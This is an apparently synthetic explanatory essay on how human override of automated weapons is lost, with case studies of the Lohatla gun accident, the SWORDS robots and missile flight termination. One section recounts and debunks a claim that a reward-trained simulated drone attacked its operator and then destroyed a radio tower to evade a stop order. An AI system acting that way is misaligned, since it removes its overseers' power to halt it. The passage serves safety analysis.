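# Loss of human override in automated weapons: the cases, their causes and the design of a reliable stop

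## What an override is and how it can be lost

An automated weapon carries out some of its aiming, steering or firing without a person directing each step. Examples include homing missiles, the rapid-fire guns that protect ships and bases from incoming rockets, and some armed drones and ground robots. The people responsible for such a weapon usually keep some power to change or halt what it is doing during operation, which is called the override. The stop, or kill switch, is the part of the override that ends the action altogether, by cutting power, blocking fire, landing the machine or destroying it.

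Loss of override means that the machine goes on acting and its operators have no command that can stop it in time. A stop that takes effect only after a gun has fired its last round does not count as a working override. Loss of override is different from malfunction. If an electrical fault swings a gun the wrong way but the gun halts as soon as its operator cuts the power, the override still works. Override can also be lost without a malfunction, as when a missile performs as designed and the people who launched it realize their mistake but can do nothing about it.

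### The override as a chain

On 17 April 1999 an American F-15E fighter launched a guided weapon at a suspected radar site in Serbia. The weapons officer steered it from the cockpit, using an infrared camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact the officer turned the weapon into an empty field. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the episode to show a person acting as a weapon's fail-safe. For the override to work, six separate things had to go right in those nine seconds, and any of them can fail.

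1. Someone notices the fault. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 needed eight minutes to discover a closed valve in the emergency cooling system, because a repair tag hid the light that showed its position.
2. That person decides to act. Crews of the American Patriot air-defence missile, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, had got into the habit of trusting the system without question.
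3. The person gives the right command. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had an airliner that was still flying normally in 2009 when they misread its behaviour and made the errors that stalled it.
4. The command arrives. Concrete, stone and steel weaken the radio signals that steer ground robots, and Shay (2010), in *Pandora’s Box*, a US Naval War College paper, puts the operator's working distance in a town at a few dozen yards.
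5. The machine accepts the command. An intruder can take the operator's place: in 2015 two hackers showed that they could seize the transmission, steering and brakes of cars on the road.
6. Something physical happens. At Three Mile Island an automatic pressure-release valve opened as designed and then stuck open. Its indicator light had failed too, so the operators did not find out for two hours and 20 minutes.

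The civil accidents in this list come from Scharre, who argues that complex military systems fail in the same ways. The stuck valve also shows how one broken link can hide another. The physical failure was at the end of the chain, and the operators at the beginning didn't correct it because they believed the valve was shut.

Even if a designer strengthens every link, one event can still break several of them. In a common-cause failure, one fault disables both the machine's control and its stop, or two stops at once. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had protection against earthquakes, loss of power and floods. In 2011 an earthquake cut the grid supply and caused a tsunami that disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. A weapon is exposed to the same kind of failure if its stop command runs through the same computer, radio or power supply as the commands it is meant to cancel.

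Physical access is the oldest protection against losing an override. Scharre notes that the automated defensive guns and missiles of 2016 were on crewed ships, bases and vehicles, with wired controls, so the crew could walk over and disable a weapon that did not respond to its console. Cutting the power by hand relies on few of the links that a radio command needs. Operators who supervise from a distance cannot do this, and their control depends on software at every step.

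### No working command, no use of it, or none built in

Accounts of runaway weapons often run together three situations that call for different remedies.

In some cases the operators try to stop the machine and cannot, because the command does not arrive, the machine does not accept it, or the machine accepts it but does not physically respond. The usual example is the anti-aircraft gun that killed nine soldiers at Lohatla, South Africa, in 2007. The remedy is to add another hardware path to the stop that shares as little as possible with the one that failed.

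In other cases the operators have a working override command but do not use it. They may have only seconds to act, or they may see no reason to intervene because the display shows a valid target, as happened to the Patriot crew that approved the first of the two shots in 2003. Clearer information, training and a slower mode of operation might have helped that crew, but a better radio link or a larger stop button would not have.

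Some weapons are designed with no override after launch. The American HARM, a missile that homes in on radar emissions, needs no further input from its operator once it has left the aircraft. Because such weapons never had an override, an inquiry will not find a broken component that caused its loss. Safety has to come from decisions made before launch about where the weapon may go, for how long, and what ends its flight or disarms it if it finds no target.

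A single machine can pass from one of these situations to another during a mission. This usually happens when the link is lost, meaning that the radio or cable connection between operator and machine fails. The machine then follows the lost-link behaviour that its designers programmed. Scharre distinguishes three rules for an armed uncrewed vehicle that has lost contact. Under a "fail-safe" rule, it attacks only targets that people approved beforehand. Under a "fail-dangerous" rule, it may also use limited force to defend itself, and under a "fail-deadly" rule, it may attack new targets that nobody has approved. A vehicle with the fail-deadly rule becomes a weapon without an override when its link fails.

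Scharre grants that the fail-deadly rule may sometimes carry less overall risk to friendly forces, but asks militaries to weigh that benefit against the risk of accidents and hacking. The claim that "the operator can halt it at any time" is true only while the link works.

### How much damage comes first

Scharre's main argument is that the risk of an automated weapon depends less on whether a person can intervene than on how much the weapon can destroy before that person does. He calls this quantity damage potential. It starts from the hazard of the task itself (a machine with 2,000-pound bombs against one with a taser) and grows with the time between the failure and the corrective action. The speed of engagement, the ammunition on board and the area the weapon can reach raise it further. Scharre gives no formula, but his factors combine roughly as follows:

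damage before the stop ≈ harm per engagement × engagements per minute × minutes until the stop takes effect

The ammunition on board limits how many rounds a runaway gun can fire, but the gun can use it all very quickly. SWORDS, a remotely operated robot with a machine gun that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007, could carry about 350 rounds for a gun that fires 750 a minute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army’s Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Continuous fire would empty it in 28 seconds. If such a gun ever ran away (no SWORDS did), a stop that took half a minute would not reduce the number of bullets fired. Shay puts the delay in controlling a ground robot by satellite from another continent at half a second, with a quarter for the picture to reach the operator and a quarter for the order to return. In that time, a robot moving at walking pace covers 18 inches, and a gun like the one on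 SWORDS would fire six rounds.

The time to intervene depends in turn on the form of human control. Some weapons stop after each engagement and wait for approval, so a person has the chance to stop a failure after one engagement. In a supervised automatic mode, the weapon engages unless a watching operator prevents it, and the damage depends on how quickly the operator understands what is going wrong. Where nobody can observe or reach the machine, it continues until it has finished its task or run out of ammunition. Scharre compares four weapons, two real and two hypothetical, that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor, and asks what each would do if the sensor mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

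| Weapon | What a person approves | Time in the air | Wrong targets before a person can halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Each launch, at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy, a loitering munition that circles in search of radars | Each launch, into a wide area | Over 2.5 hours | One per munition already launched |
| Hypothetical drone that asks before firing | Each target | Hours | One |
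| Hypothetical drone that chooses its own targets | The mission | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The sensor fault is the same in every row. The Harpy is worse than the HARM because it has more time and space to find a wrong target, and because its operators may be unable to recall those already in the air. The drone that chooses its own targets is worse still because it can repeat the mistake.

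Other autonomous weapons of the same type can also make the same error at the same time. They share their software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all, and Scharre wants militaries to add up the potential damage from every such weapon operating at once. People make mistakes constantly, but thousands of them rarely make the same mistake at the same moment. He compares a person who approves each engagement to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too quickly, because each approval is a chance to stop the weapon between one failure and the next.

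Scharre acknowledges that a ship may be lost while waiting for a person to approve each shot, because a salvo of rockets or missiles can arrive faster than a crew can approve shots one by one. For this reason, more than 30 countries had defensive systems with supervised automatic modes when he wrote. His comparison also leaves open how often each design fails. A weapon that needs no approval might fail so rarely that it does less harm on average, and Scharre allows that its failure rate could be lower than that of a weapon under human control. He replies that the rare failure could be very large. He supports this claim about the worst case with analogies from power stations and stock markets and with an imagined Patriot that nobody could switch off, but he offers no instance of a fleet of weapons attacking its own side. His ranking of the four designs doesn't depend on such an instance, though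 estimating the likelihood of such a disaster would require much more evidence than a single case.

### Where the evidence comes from

Few documented failures involve a loaded weapon in combat. Many involve test missiles or target drones, the uncrewed aircraft that gun and missile crews use for practice. These cases are relevant because the last links of the chain are the same with or without a warhead. For example, a flight termination system, which is separate from a missile's guidance and ends its flight on command or automatically, needs a receiver, a power supply, logic and a device that physically ends the flight. A dead battery disables that system whether or not the missile is armed. Test ranges also record more than battlefields do. Test failures are weaker evidence about the early links, because a range has a safety officer dedicated to watching for trouble, a cleared area below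 and no enemy jamming the signal.

The kind of source matters as much as the kind of machine. A military board of inquiry can question witnesses and take the machine apart, so its findings on how the accident happened usually deserve the most weight. But the organisation that operated the weapon often appoints the board, defines its task and decides how much of its report to publish. Released test reports and research studies can show that people knew of a fault years before the accident. A minister's statement is brief and commits the government to one version of events, sometimes before the investigators have finished. Journalists get there sooner and may talk to witnesses whom no official has coached, but they seldom see the machine or its logs.

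Memoirs and late interviews can record what the operator believed and why he or she hesitated, which logs do not, but they appear long after the event. For the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who judged in 1983 that a warning of five American missiles was a computer error, Scharre cites a newspaper article from 1999 and a documentary from 2014. Scharre has weaker evidence for the story that eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line, for which he cites a retired general's remarks on CNN. The story may well be true, but it is too thinly sourced for a designer to rely on its details of the computer failure.

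Three rough grades of evidence are enough for most purposes. A mechanism is documented when an investigation with access to the machine has published its findings. It is attested when a named person with direct knowledge has described it on the record, and the weight of that account depends on what the person stood to gain. Any other mechanism is only reported, no matter how many outlets have repeated it, because articles that copy the same conference remark all rest on one source.

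Even well-documented cases are an unrepresentative sample. Deaths and wreckage on another country's territory force disclosure, but a fault that an alert operator ends in two seconds may leave only a line in a maintenance log, so successful overrides mostly go unseen. Countries with a free press and inquisitive parliaments will also seem to have more accidents. Because nobody publishes the hours of operation that passed without incident, public cases can show how an override fails but not how often. Scharre illustrates why the number of exposures matters. A one-in-10,000 chance of hitting a friend sounds safe, but in a campaign with millions of encounters it would result in hundreds of such hits.

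### The drone that "killed its operator"

In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. The Society published a summary, and the software developer Willison (2023) quoted its key sentence on his blog. The summary described a "simulated test" in which a drone was tasked with destroying anti-aircraft missile sites while a human gave the final go or no-go. Because training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, it came to treat the human's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator. Hamilton added, in remarks reprinted by Gizmodo Australia, that after further training penalised killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the order to stop.

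The claim became more alarming as it spread. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces a widely shared tweet whose text does not mention a simulation; the word appeared only in an attached screenshot. Anyone who read only the text would have thought that Air Force personnel had died.

The Society amended its page on 2 June. Dunya News' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* quotes the new text, in which Hamilton said that he had misspoken, that the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that "we've never run that experiment". The Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek also denied that any such simulation had taken place. In Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), she suggested that others had probably taken the colonel's remarks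 out of context, whereas Hamilton blamed his own wording. The Society's original sentence fits Hamilton's explanation better.

The original account named no date, place, unit or software that anyone could check, and its only source later withdrew it. Those facts settle the matter as far as the evidence goes. The air force's denial alone would not, because an air force has every reason to deny such a test. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023), a PolitiFact fact-check, records that Hamilton continued to call the outcome plausible. A designer can reasonably use the scenario as a prompt, since it describes a machine whose training rewards breaking the override chain, first at the operator and then at the radio link, but it should not be counted as a case of lost override.

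### The robots that "turned their guns"

The SWORDS case is harder because something did happen. Three of the robots went to Iraq in June 2007. In April 2008, at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh, someone asked Kevin Fahey, the Army's programme executive for ground forces, what had become of them. *Popular Mechanics* reported his answer: "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". The same article included the most important qualification, Fahey's confirmation that the robots never opened fire when they were not supposed to. The blog opswarfare (2008) preserves that paragraph in *Is it really an issue of "being taken out of context"?*

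The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) added that the robot had swivelled round and apparently tried to aim at its own side. Fahey is not quoted as saying where the gun pointed, and much of the article is plainly a joke, with "electropulse zap bombs" among the ways troops might have put down the revolt. *Killer Robots or Killer Headlines?*, a blog post by the software company Wind River, cites a Gizmodo headline saying the Army had pulled the plug "for 10-20 Years". Fahey had used that figure, but only in a hypothetical. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* gives his fuller remark that if something went badly wrong, it might keep the Army from fielding an armed robot for 10 to 20 years.

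The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, then called the story an urban legend. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* reports at second hand that the company's spokesperson counted three uncommanded movements, all before the robot received its safety certificate. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. In the third, a motor burned out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. The company said it had since doubled the soldering and added redundant circuits. Fahey confirmed by email that the robots were still deployed.

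That correction also needs checking, because it came from a company that was selling robots. Foster-Miller's own vice president, Robert Quinn, told Magnuson that the three machines stood in fixed positions behind sandbags because senior Army leaders thought them unsafe for combat missions. Fahey said that technical concerns had halted their use, that the turret had moved without a command, and that "everybody lost confidence in it". He blamed an urgent order that had left no time for thorough engineering. An Army project office told *Popular Mechanics* only that "some technical issues still remain". Shay, writing in 2010, found that the Army had never publicly explained what happened.

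The robots had moved without a command at least three times, according to named people at the maker and in the Army, but no published investigation confirms this. The robots had not left Iraq or fired on their own, and there is no evidence that they had aimed at anyone. The turret movement that Fahey described may be one of the two wiring faults on the company's list or a separate event; nobody has said which. None of these accounts covers whether an operator tried to stop the robot while it was moving or whether the stop worked.

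## Stopping a gun that turns or fires on its own

A machine gun normally stops firing when the gunner releases the trigger. A runaway gun keeps firing because a faulty part no longer catches the mechanism between shots. A US Army manual for the .50-calibre machine gun, archived by The Black Vault, lists three causes: a bent trigger lever, burrs on the surfaces where that lever meets the sear (the catch that holds the firing mechanism back), and a jammed or broken trigger on the side plate. If the fault develops during firing, the gunner discovers it on releasing the trigger. If the fault was already there, the gun starts to fire as soon as its moving parts have slid forward for the second time.

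The Army's drill for stopping a gun that fires on its own doesn't rely on the trigger. The crew keeps the gun aimed at the target and twists the ammunition belt until the gun jams. Nobody may unlatch the cover, and the crew waits five minutes before clearing the gun, in case the hot barrel sets off a cartridge still inside. The broken part is replaced only after the gun has been cleared.

Twisting the belt works for all three causes because it cuts off the supply of cartridges without relying on the trigger mechanism. The crew holds the aim before twisting the belt, so that the rounds still being fired go where they do least harm. But the drill works only if the belt is exposed and within arm's reach, and a person can hold the gun steady.

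Maintenance can also cause a runaway. The US Army's *TM 9-1005-201-10*, the operator's manual for the M249 light machine gun, warns soldiers that removing the trigger mechanism from a loaded weapon will make it fire. The sear comes out with the mechanism, so nothing holds the bolt back.

### Lohatla, 12 October 2007

The gun that killed nine South African soldiers at the Lohatla training ground had also just been repaired. It was an Oerlikon 35 mm Mk V, a Swiss-designed anti-aircraft gun with two barrels on a towed mount. Rheinmetall's *Oerlikon Twin Gun GDF009 TREO*, the maker's data sheet for a later version, says the gun weighs more than eight tonnes, fires 550 rounds a minute from each barrel and turns at 115 degrees a second. The mount can turn in full circles without limit, because aircraft may come from any direction. No crew could hold such a gun on target by hand, and they could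 not stop it by twisting the ammunition belt, because it feeds from magazines.

*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister's statement to parliament, is the fullest official account of the day. An air-defence regiment had been training at Lohatla for a month, at first without ammunition, and on 12 October one of its batteries was to fire live rounds for the first time. Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart and facing the same way, each with a crew of four. Their targets were on the ground, 1,500 to 2,000 metres away.

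The crews had set the guns to manual. In that mode they sight the gun on the target and then clamp the barrel so it cannot move sideways. In electric mode the barrel moves freely and a computer keeps it within boundaries the crew has set. Manual mode has no computerised boundary, so only the clamp kept the guns pointing down the range.

During the shoot the gun at the far right of the row had a stoppage. Technicians repaired it while the other guns went on firing, which Lekota called a normal drill. When the repaired gun's crew resumed, the gun swung completely to the left, along the row, and one barrel fired a burst. The shells hit the nearest gun and killed or wounded soldiers at every gun beyond it. Lekota counted nine dead and 15 injured, though some later reports give 14 injured. The seven crews to the left numbered only 28 people at full strength.

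### How long the gun fired

Published accounts of the burst's length differ by a factor of about 200. A designer has to establish how long it lasted before drawing any lesson, because the length determines whether a person could have stopped the gun.

*9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the next morning, gave the longest version. It described a gun that swung through full circles and fired until it had emptied two 250-round magazines. It also reported that an unnamed woman officer risked her life to shut the gun down and failed "because the computer gremlin had taken over".

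Lekota told parliament that the burst was much shorter, with 15 to 20 shots from one barrel. It lasted "under a second" according to his published text, and one-eighth of a second according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), a news-agency report of the same speech. The published text is dated Friday, the day of the accident, but includes work that officials completed by Saturday evening, so somebody wrote or revised it later. The news report dates the speech to the following Tuesday.

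Three months later, the technology journalist Engelbrecht (2008) gave another version in *Software acquitted*, in which the gun turned 90 degrees and fired eight shells in two seconds. The article attributed this version to the minister's speech, but the published text of the speech does not contain those figures.

At 550 rounds a minute, a barrel fires about nine rounds a second, or one every 0.11 seconds. This rate is for the later version of the gun, but it is probably close enough, because Hosken and colleagues gave the same rate for the gun at Lohatla.

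| Version | Claimed burst | What one barrel can do | Time for a person to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, 13 October 2007 | Two 250-round magazines emptied | 250 rounds take 27 seconds | Enough to reach a switch, if the approach is safe |
| Minister's speech, as a news agency reported it | 15 to 20 rounds in one-eighth of a second | One round, perhaps two | None |
| Minister's published text | 15 to 20 rounds in under a second | About nine rounds in a second | Enough only to release a trigger or press a button already under the hand |
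| Technology press, January 2008 | Eight rounds in two seconds | About 18 rounds in two seconds | Little more than a reflex |

The burst cannot have lasted an eighth of a second, because firing 15 to 20 rounds in that time would require a rate of at least 7,200 rounds a minute from one barrel, 13 times the published rate. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) compounded the error by combining the two extremes, describing a burst that lasted an eighth of a second and ended because the gun had run out of ammunition.

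"Under a second" is also too short for one barrel, which would need 1.6 to 2.2 seconds to fire 15 to 20 rounds. Both barrels together could have fired them in about one second, but Lekota specified one barrel. His count fits the two seconds in Engelbrecht's account very well. Eight rounds would also fit if the two seconds included the swing, since a quarter turn takes about 0.8 seconds at the data sheet's speed and firing eight rounds takes another 0.9. The most likely reconstruction is a swing of about a second followed by one or two seconds of fire.

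The newspaper version has other problems besides its length. Lekota gave the magazine capacity as 137 rounds. Two such magazines hold 274, close to the 280 rounds that Rheinmetall lists for the later gun, so 500 rounds would not have fitted. Hosken and colleagues also counted five guns in the position, while Lekota counted eight.

The wounds also suggest that the gun fired one burst along the row. According to the Mail & Guardian's report, Lekota told parliament that the shells had struck the casualties from the right, and that survivors had lost right hands or right legs. A gun spinning through full circles would have scattered its shells in every direction. The Mail & Guardian's *Investigation into military accident under way* (2007) mentions one exception, a private whom an object had hit in the back, but he may have turned round.

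This weakens the usual account of Lohatla, in which an officer gives a stop command and the gun does not respond. The only evidence for that command is one newspaper story, by reporters who did not know the officer's name or whether she had survived. She may well have run towards the gun. But a person waiting for a signal with a finger on a button needs about a quarter of a second to press it, and someone who first has to understand what is happening and cross to the gun needs several seconds. The F-15E officer who steered his weapon away from the church had nine seconds, and his hand was already on the control.

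It is also unclear from the accounts why the burst ended with most of a magazine unfired. The gunner may have let go of the trigger, or the gun may have jammed again. If releasing the trigger ended the burst, this was not a runaway gun in the narrow sense, because the trigger worked and the failure was in where the barrel pointed.

### What broke

Theories about the cause circulated within a week. Jim O'Halloran of *Jane's Land-Based Air Defence*, a reference work, suggested that a jammed shell had exploded and ignited the ammunition in its canisters, which would have sent the turret spinning. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quotes him as saying "it is not a robot gone out of control". Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South African air-defence guns, told ITWeb that he could not believe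 the fault was purely mechanical and that investigators should ask for the details of the software.

The military board of inquiry found a different mechanical fault from the one O'Halloran describes. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the minister described it at a briefing on 25 January 2008. Gun number 124 had a broken connection between the traverse gearbox, which turns the mount, and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Engelbrecht adds that the board and the police both ruled out a software fault and human negligence.

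The board also found that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The trade publication Army Technology calls them spring pins and blames them for the deaths.

The minister's summary did not explain how a broken connection made the gun turn. The lever may have stood at "hand" while the gearbox remained coupled to the motor, so that the motor drove the gun round. Or the gearbox may have been coupled to neither the motor nor the hand drive, leaving the mount free to turn. The recoil of one barrel could then have pushed the mount round, because each barrel of a twin gun sits to one side of the pivot. Cutting the power would stop the gun only in the first case, but a solid block in the path of the mount would work in both.

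He also did not explain why the clamp, which was supposed to prevent this movement, did not do so. Either it failed, nobody had refastened it after the repair, or it held the gun through the part that broke. In the last case, one sheared pin would have removed both the control over the gun's direction and the safeguard against unwanted movement, which is a common-cause failure.

The ten sheared pins suggest that a broken pin was not enough by itself to make a gun swing round, since one gun in five had the fault but only one is known to have done so. The repair and the clamp are the obvious candidates for what else contributed that day. The count also shows that ordinary firing is a poor test for this kind of defect. Lekota told parliament that in the same exercise two days earlier, all eight guns had each fired 500 to 800 rounds without trouble.

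These findings deserve more weight than a minister's statement usually does, because two investigations with access to the gun reached the same broad conclusion. But the public has seen only summaries, although Lekota had promised parliament that he would publish the results. His spokesman thought the whole report was unlikely to appear, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). In the same article, Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member, objected that nobody could then check how the board had reasoned. Groenewald was still asking for the report under a later minister, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*. The broken connection is well attested, but no published investigation documents the sequence of events that followed from it.

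### End-stops and firing cut-outs

Young did not accept that nobody had been negligent. He told Engelbrecht that the available information suggested the gun's end-stops were not in place. An end-stop is a physical block that keeps a gun from turning beyond a set arc. Young said the end-stops on this gun would also have disconnected the mount's electrical and hydraulic systems.

His record on this accident is mixed. He suspected the software, which the board ruled out, and he did not say where his information about the end-stops came from. But he had raised the question in his first interview, days after the accident and long before the findings, and he had seen the danger himself. He told ITWeb that at firing trials in the mid-1990s he "personally saw a gun go out of control several times". The trial team strung a rope between steel poles on either side of the gun to keep it from swinging,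 but the gun eventually knocked the poles down.

Groenewald also referred to static safety pins that limit the area into which the gun can fire. Neither man could cite a published document, but the accident supports their main point. The gun turned completely to the left, so it had no effective end-stop on that side. Only the unpublished report could show whether someone had left the stop off or it had given way.

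If end-stops had blocked each gun from turning more than 10 degrees either side of its line of fire, it could still, by a rough calculation, have covered a strip more than 500 metres wide at a range of 1,500 metres. That is ample for a shoot at fixed targets. However fast the gun turned and however long it fired, every shell would have gone down the range and none towards the neighbouring gun, 90 degrees away. An end-stop works even if nobody notices the fault, and it works equally well whether software, a motor or a broken pin caused the movement.

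The poles and rope at the trials were a kind of end-stop, and they failed because the moving mount overpowered them. A designer should make the end-stop strong enough to stop the heaviest rotating load at full speed with the motor still driving.

Young's description includes a power cut-off because a motor that keeps pushing may eventually break the block or its own gears. The cut-off should be a switch that the mount strikes as it reaches the limit, and it should interrupt the power supply directly. If the switch only sends a message to the gun's computer, a computer fault can leave the power on.

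Cutting power to the mount may not stop the gun from firing. Like many automatic weapons, the 35 mm cannon uses gas from its own cartridges to reload, so if the sear failed, the gun could keep firing without electricity or hydraulic pressure. The limit therefore also needs to stop the firing itself by blocking the sear and preferably the feed, as machine-gun crews do when they twist the belt to stop a runaway gun.

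End-stops suit a firing range, but an anti-aircraft gun in combat may have to turn through the whole circle. Designers can give such a gun a firing cut-out, which lets it turn freely but interrupts its fire whenever the barrel points into a forbidden sector. Warships use cut-outs to keep guns from hitting the ship's own masts and superstructure. A cut-out must measure accurately where the barrel points, and the broken connection at Lohatla shows why designers should take that measurement from the rotating mount itself. If they take it from a lever or motor shaft, it will be wrong once the part joining the lever or shaft to the mount has sheared. A cut-out also does not protect a friendly ship inside the permitted sector, which contributed to accidents with the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships.

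The Mk V's computerised boundaries similarly limited the gun's movement, but only in electric mode. A limit that stops working when the crew changes mode leaves the gun least protected while people are working on it by hand. The physical limit should work in every mode, and the crew should have to remove it deliberately, in plain view of the safety officer, before the gun can turn further.

### The crews, the repair and the earlier fault

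One gun's failure caused 24 casualties because the guns stood in a row. Lekota said that the army had placed them 20 metres apart for instructional purposes, and this put seven crews in the eighth gun's line of fire. Greater spacing would have helped very little, because the gun's effective range is 4,000 metres. At the muzzle velocity on Rheinmetall's data sheet, 1,175 metres a second, a shell covers the 140 metres to the far end of the row in about an eighth of a second. Earth banks between the guns would have offered some protection, and so would firing one gun at a time with the other crews behind cover.

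The minister's account does not establish that the repair caused the swing, but it is still reasonable to treat a newly repaired gun as unproven. The technicians had cleared a stoppage, which is a firing fault. Testing that the gun fired again would not have shown whether the clamp held or the drive lever still moved the gearbox. Those checks require an unloaded gun. The crew can set the lever to each position, confirm that the mount moves or stays still as it should, push against the clamp, and turn the gun gently against both end-stops. At Lohatla this would have meant pausing for some minutes and keeping the neighbouring crews out of the line of the barrel until the repaired gun had fired a short burst safely.

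The inquiry's technical committee, headed by independent engineers and scientists, found that a pin had failed earlier on a similar gun in another country. According to Lekota, the manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure, how to correct it or what maintenance the pins required. He did not know whether anyone had died in the earlier incident.

This is only the government's account, and the government faced compensation claims. Lekota would not name the manufacturer and did not know whether it accepted responsibility. Young's recollections suggest that the manufacturer and the army may have communicated poorly partly because South Africa was under an arms embargo when it upgraded the guns in the 1990s, and Oerlikon took no part in the work. He had also heard that the company warned that the Mk V was not designed for fully automatic control. If the army changed the guns without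 the manufacturer, each would have known things about them that the other did not.

A fault notice would have taken little effort, and it would have let the army inspect 48 guns for one small part before the accident. The army would presumably have found many of the ten broken pins. Instead, the inspection began after nine people had died. The Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reports that the soldiers' union had demanded an inspection in December, arguing that there was now reason to doubt every weapon of similar age and function. The sheared pins showed that this doubt was justified. Buyers of automated weapons can write a contract that requires the maker to report such failures in any customer's guns. They can also exchange reports directly with other armies so that they do not depend on the maker alone.

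The South African army suspended all firing of its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a parliamentary reply on the People's Assembly website. The board recommended that the guns be inspected and maintained before any further use in training, which was to go ahead without live ammunition. It also called for a redesign to make them safer to handle, and for new operational tests before the army accepted them again.

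It is harder to establish how much of the redesign took place. Army Technology records a later order for spares and accessories worth $446,898. Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group* describes a contract for new fire-control units and for refitting some of the guns to fire a more advanced shell. Those improvements make a gun more accurate but do not protect a crew standing beside a mount that can still turn towards them.

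## Destroying a missile or drone that no longer obeys

When a missile or drone leaves its course, people on the ground can only let it fly on or end the flight from a distance, because they cannot restrict its movement with an end-stop or reach it to cut its power. Test ranges prepare for this by installing a flight termination system on the vehicle. If that system fails or was never fitted, the last resort is to shoot the vehicle down.

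American test ranges share one standard for these systems, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319. Sweden's Esrange space centre also follows it, with minor changes, according to the *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process* from SSC, the company that runs the site.

### From the tracking screen to the charge

Radar or satellite navigation shows where the missile or drone is, and telemetry, the stream of measurements it radios back, shows whether its systems are working. A range safety officer compares its position with limits that the range set before the flight and decides whether to end the flight. The range's safety staff control the termination console, and the team whose missile is flying may not trigger the system without their approval. This separation is sensible because people who have spent years on a missile have a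 strong motive to delay destroying it.

The officer cannot wait until the machine reaches the edge of the cleared area. Most American ranges accept up to a quarter of a second between the command and the physical termination. Tracking, display, human reaction and transmission all add to that, and the wreckage keeps moving afterwards. The officer's limit therefore has to lie inside the real boundary by at least this distance:

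margin ≈ speed × total delay + distance the debris travels

At 600 mph, a missile covers 880 feet a second. If the whole sequence takes five seconds, the missile flies 4,400 feet before it is destroyed, only 220 of them during the quarter-second on board. In that case, a faster detonator would shorten the flight very little compared with a clearer display.

The command is a coded radio signal. One type of receiver responds to four tones. Tones A and C together arm the system, and A and B together terminate the flight only after the arming command. The signal must reach the missile even if it is tumbling, when any side may face the transmitter. The Range Commanders Council therefore requires the signal to be at least 12 decibels stronger than the receiver needs, or about 16 times the power, over 95 per cent of the directions around the vehicle. For a solid-fuel rocket, engineers must also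 assume that the exhaust weakens a signal from directly behind by a factor of at least 100.

On board, the receiver passes the command directly to an arming device. Until someone arms it, this device keeps a mechanical barrier or a break in the circuit between the power supply and the explosive. The crew normally arms it before arming the engine's ignition, so that the missile cannot take off with its termination system unarmed. A battery powers the rest of the termination system.

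How a termination command works depends on the machine. On the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, according to NASA, the fire command discharged a capacitor into a detonator. The detonation travelled through the arming device and a detonating fuse to a linear shaped charge, a long strip of explosive, which cut the motor case open along 70 per cent of its length. Opening the case of a solid-fuel motor releases the pressure that produces its thrust. On a liquid-fuel rocket, valves can cut the thrust by closing the fuel and oxidiser lines, or a charge can do so by rupturing the tanks. A drone may need no explosive, because forcing its control surfaces to one side leaves it unable to glide. With any method, the termination must be irrevocable and must not detonate the propellant.

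The sequence worked on 19 February 1960, when the Discoverer X rocket began to oscillate immediately after lift-off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. According to a declassified report released by the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency, the safety officer destroyed the rocket less than a minute into the flight, at about 21,000 feet. Large pieces still landed as far as 11 miles to the south. The debris can easily matter more than the delay in the formula above.

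### The Snark, 5 December 1956

The Snark was an American cruise missile, a 48,000-pound pilotless jet meant to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. The fullest account of its 62nd test flight is *The Day They Lost the Snark* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) by J.P. Anderson, who had joined a contractor on the same test range in 1956. The missile was meant to fly from Cape Canaveral in Florida to the area around Puerto Rico and back. It carried no active warhead, according to *The Biggest, Baddest Crash You've Never Heard Of* (Dunning, 2011).

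The programme had a poor record. In 1954 and 1955 its maker, Northrop, launched 11 Snarks that it intended to recover and got none back. But the three previous flights in this series, which tested a new guidance system, had all turned round over Grand Turk Island and returned as programmed.

This time radar showed the missile drifting eight miles to the right for every 100 it flew. That error of less than five degrees adds up to 76 miles over the 950 miles to Puerto Rico. The missile also stopped responding to the steering commands that should have corrected the drift.

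A chain of island stations tracked missiles along the route. When the Snark reached Mayaguana in the Bahamas, the safety officer there was ordered to terminate the flight, but the destruct signals had no effect. The stations on Grand Turk, Puerto Rico and St Lucia picked up the missile further along, and their commands also failed. Staff on St Lucia later told a visitor that four men had circled the safety console in a kind of conga line, each stopping to try the destruct signal.

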